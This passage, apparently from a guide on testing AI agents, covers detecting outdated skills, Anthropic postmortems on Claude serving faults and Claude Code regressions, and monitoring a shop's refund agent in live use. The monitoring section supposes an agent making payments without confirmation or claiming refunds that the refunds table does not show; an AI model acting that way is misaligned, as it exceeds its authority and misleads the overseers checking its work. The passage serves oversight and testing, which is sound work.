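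Among the 49 real skills, SkillGuard missed 10 of the 22 already known to be out of date. It flagged the other 12, plus two more that the researchers later decided were also out of date. It works best on explicit details such as addresses and version numbers, and less well when a service changes how it authenticates users or structures its data.

The alarms also help with repairs. A model repaired 10% of cases in one attempt when told only that a skill was out of date, and 78% when told which assumption had failed.

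Running the instructions catches more than reading them, but only if the test environment changes when the real one does. The checklist recommends a frozen environment so that results stay comparable, but a simulated payment service will keep accepting the old request format after the real one has stopped. The shop therefore needs a few small tests outside the main suite. A program can call the payment company's own test service each day and confirm that a harmless request still returns the expected fields.

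### The provider can change the model's behaviour

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change on 29 August, that share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

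Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. According to Anthropic, Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so it still passed the tests. The evaluations were also noisy, and the faults affected different platforms at different rates. Anthropic adds that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. In response, it developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

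The shop's nightly suite could easily have missed the fault too. If 0.8% of runs reach a faulty server, a batch of 50 has only a one-in-three chance of including such a run. The suite would probably catch a larger fault in a single night, such as the fall from 93% to 71% in Bhardwaj's ticket-routing example.

A later case involved changes to a product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

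| Change | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The default amount of reasoning went from high to medium | Faster replies that users found less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| A caching bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour | A forgetful agent that repeated itself | 26 March to 10 April |
| A new line in the prompt limited the length of messages | Worse coding | 16 to 20 April |

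The underlying model service was unaffected. The caching bug got through code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, partly because it appeared only after a long pause. Weeks of testing showed no regression from the prompt line, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. The shop couldn't easily detect such a small effect either, because detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes nearly 2,000 runs of each version.

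Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite for every change to that prompt, to test the effect of individual lines by removing them, and to release risky changes gradually. The caching bug is also a reason to add a task to the refund suite in which the customer waits until the next morning to confirm.

### Apply the same checks to live runs

Most of the shop's code checks need no stored answer, so they can run on every real refund. The state machine can detect payments made without confirmation, and another check can compare each refund the agent claims with the refunds table. Checks that compare the result with an expected end state work only in tests. The shop can send a random sample of live runs to a model judge, as described earlier.

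In the live database, the outcome check needs to select only the refunds made by the run it is checking, which it can do if `issue_refund` writes the run's identifier into each row. In a test, any unexpected row in the refunds table came from the agent, but hundreds of other refunds may appear in the live database on the same day.

A payment without confirmation should trigger an immediate alert. For less serious problems, such as repeated calls or high token use, the shop can watch how the rate changes from week to week. Live rates also change when the requests change, for example when customers return Christmas presents in January. Comparing live rates with the nightly suite's results helps find the cause. If both get worse, the likely cause is the model or the workflow. If only the live runs get worse, the shop should first look at the requests and the real outside services.

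Monitoring finds a fault only after it has reached a customer, so a new version should handle only a small share of requests at first. A version given 5% of 10,000 monthly refunds would handle about 17 a day, enough to reveal a serious fault within days.

The checks also can't find problems that nobody thought to check for, so complaints and reversed refunds remain useful. In the course example, the team responsible for an incident writes a test for it, which stays in the suite permanently. Anthropic suggests tracking how long this takes, and how many regressions the suite catches compared with how many reach customers.
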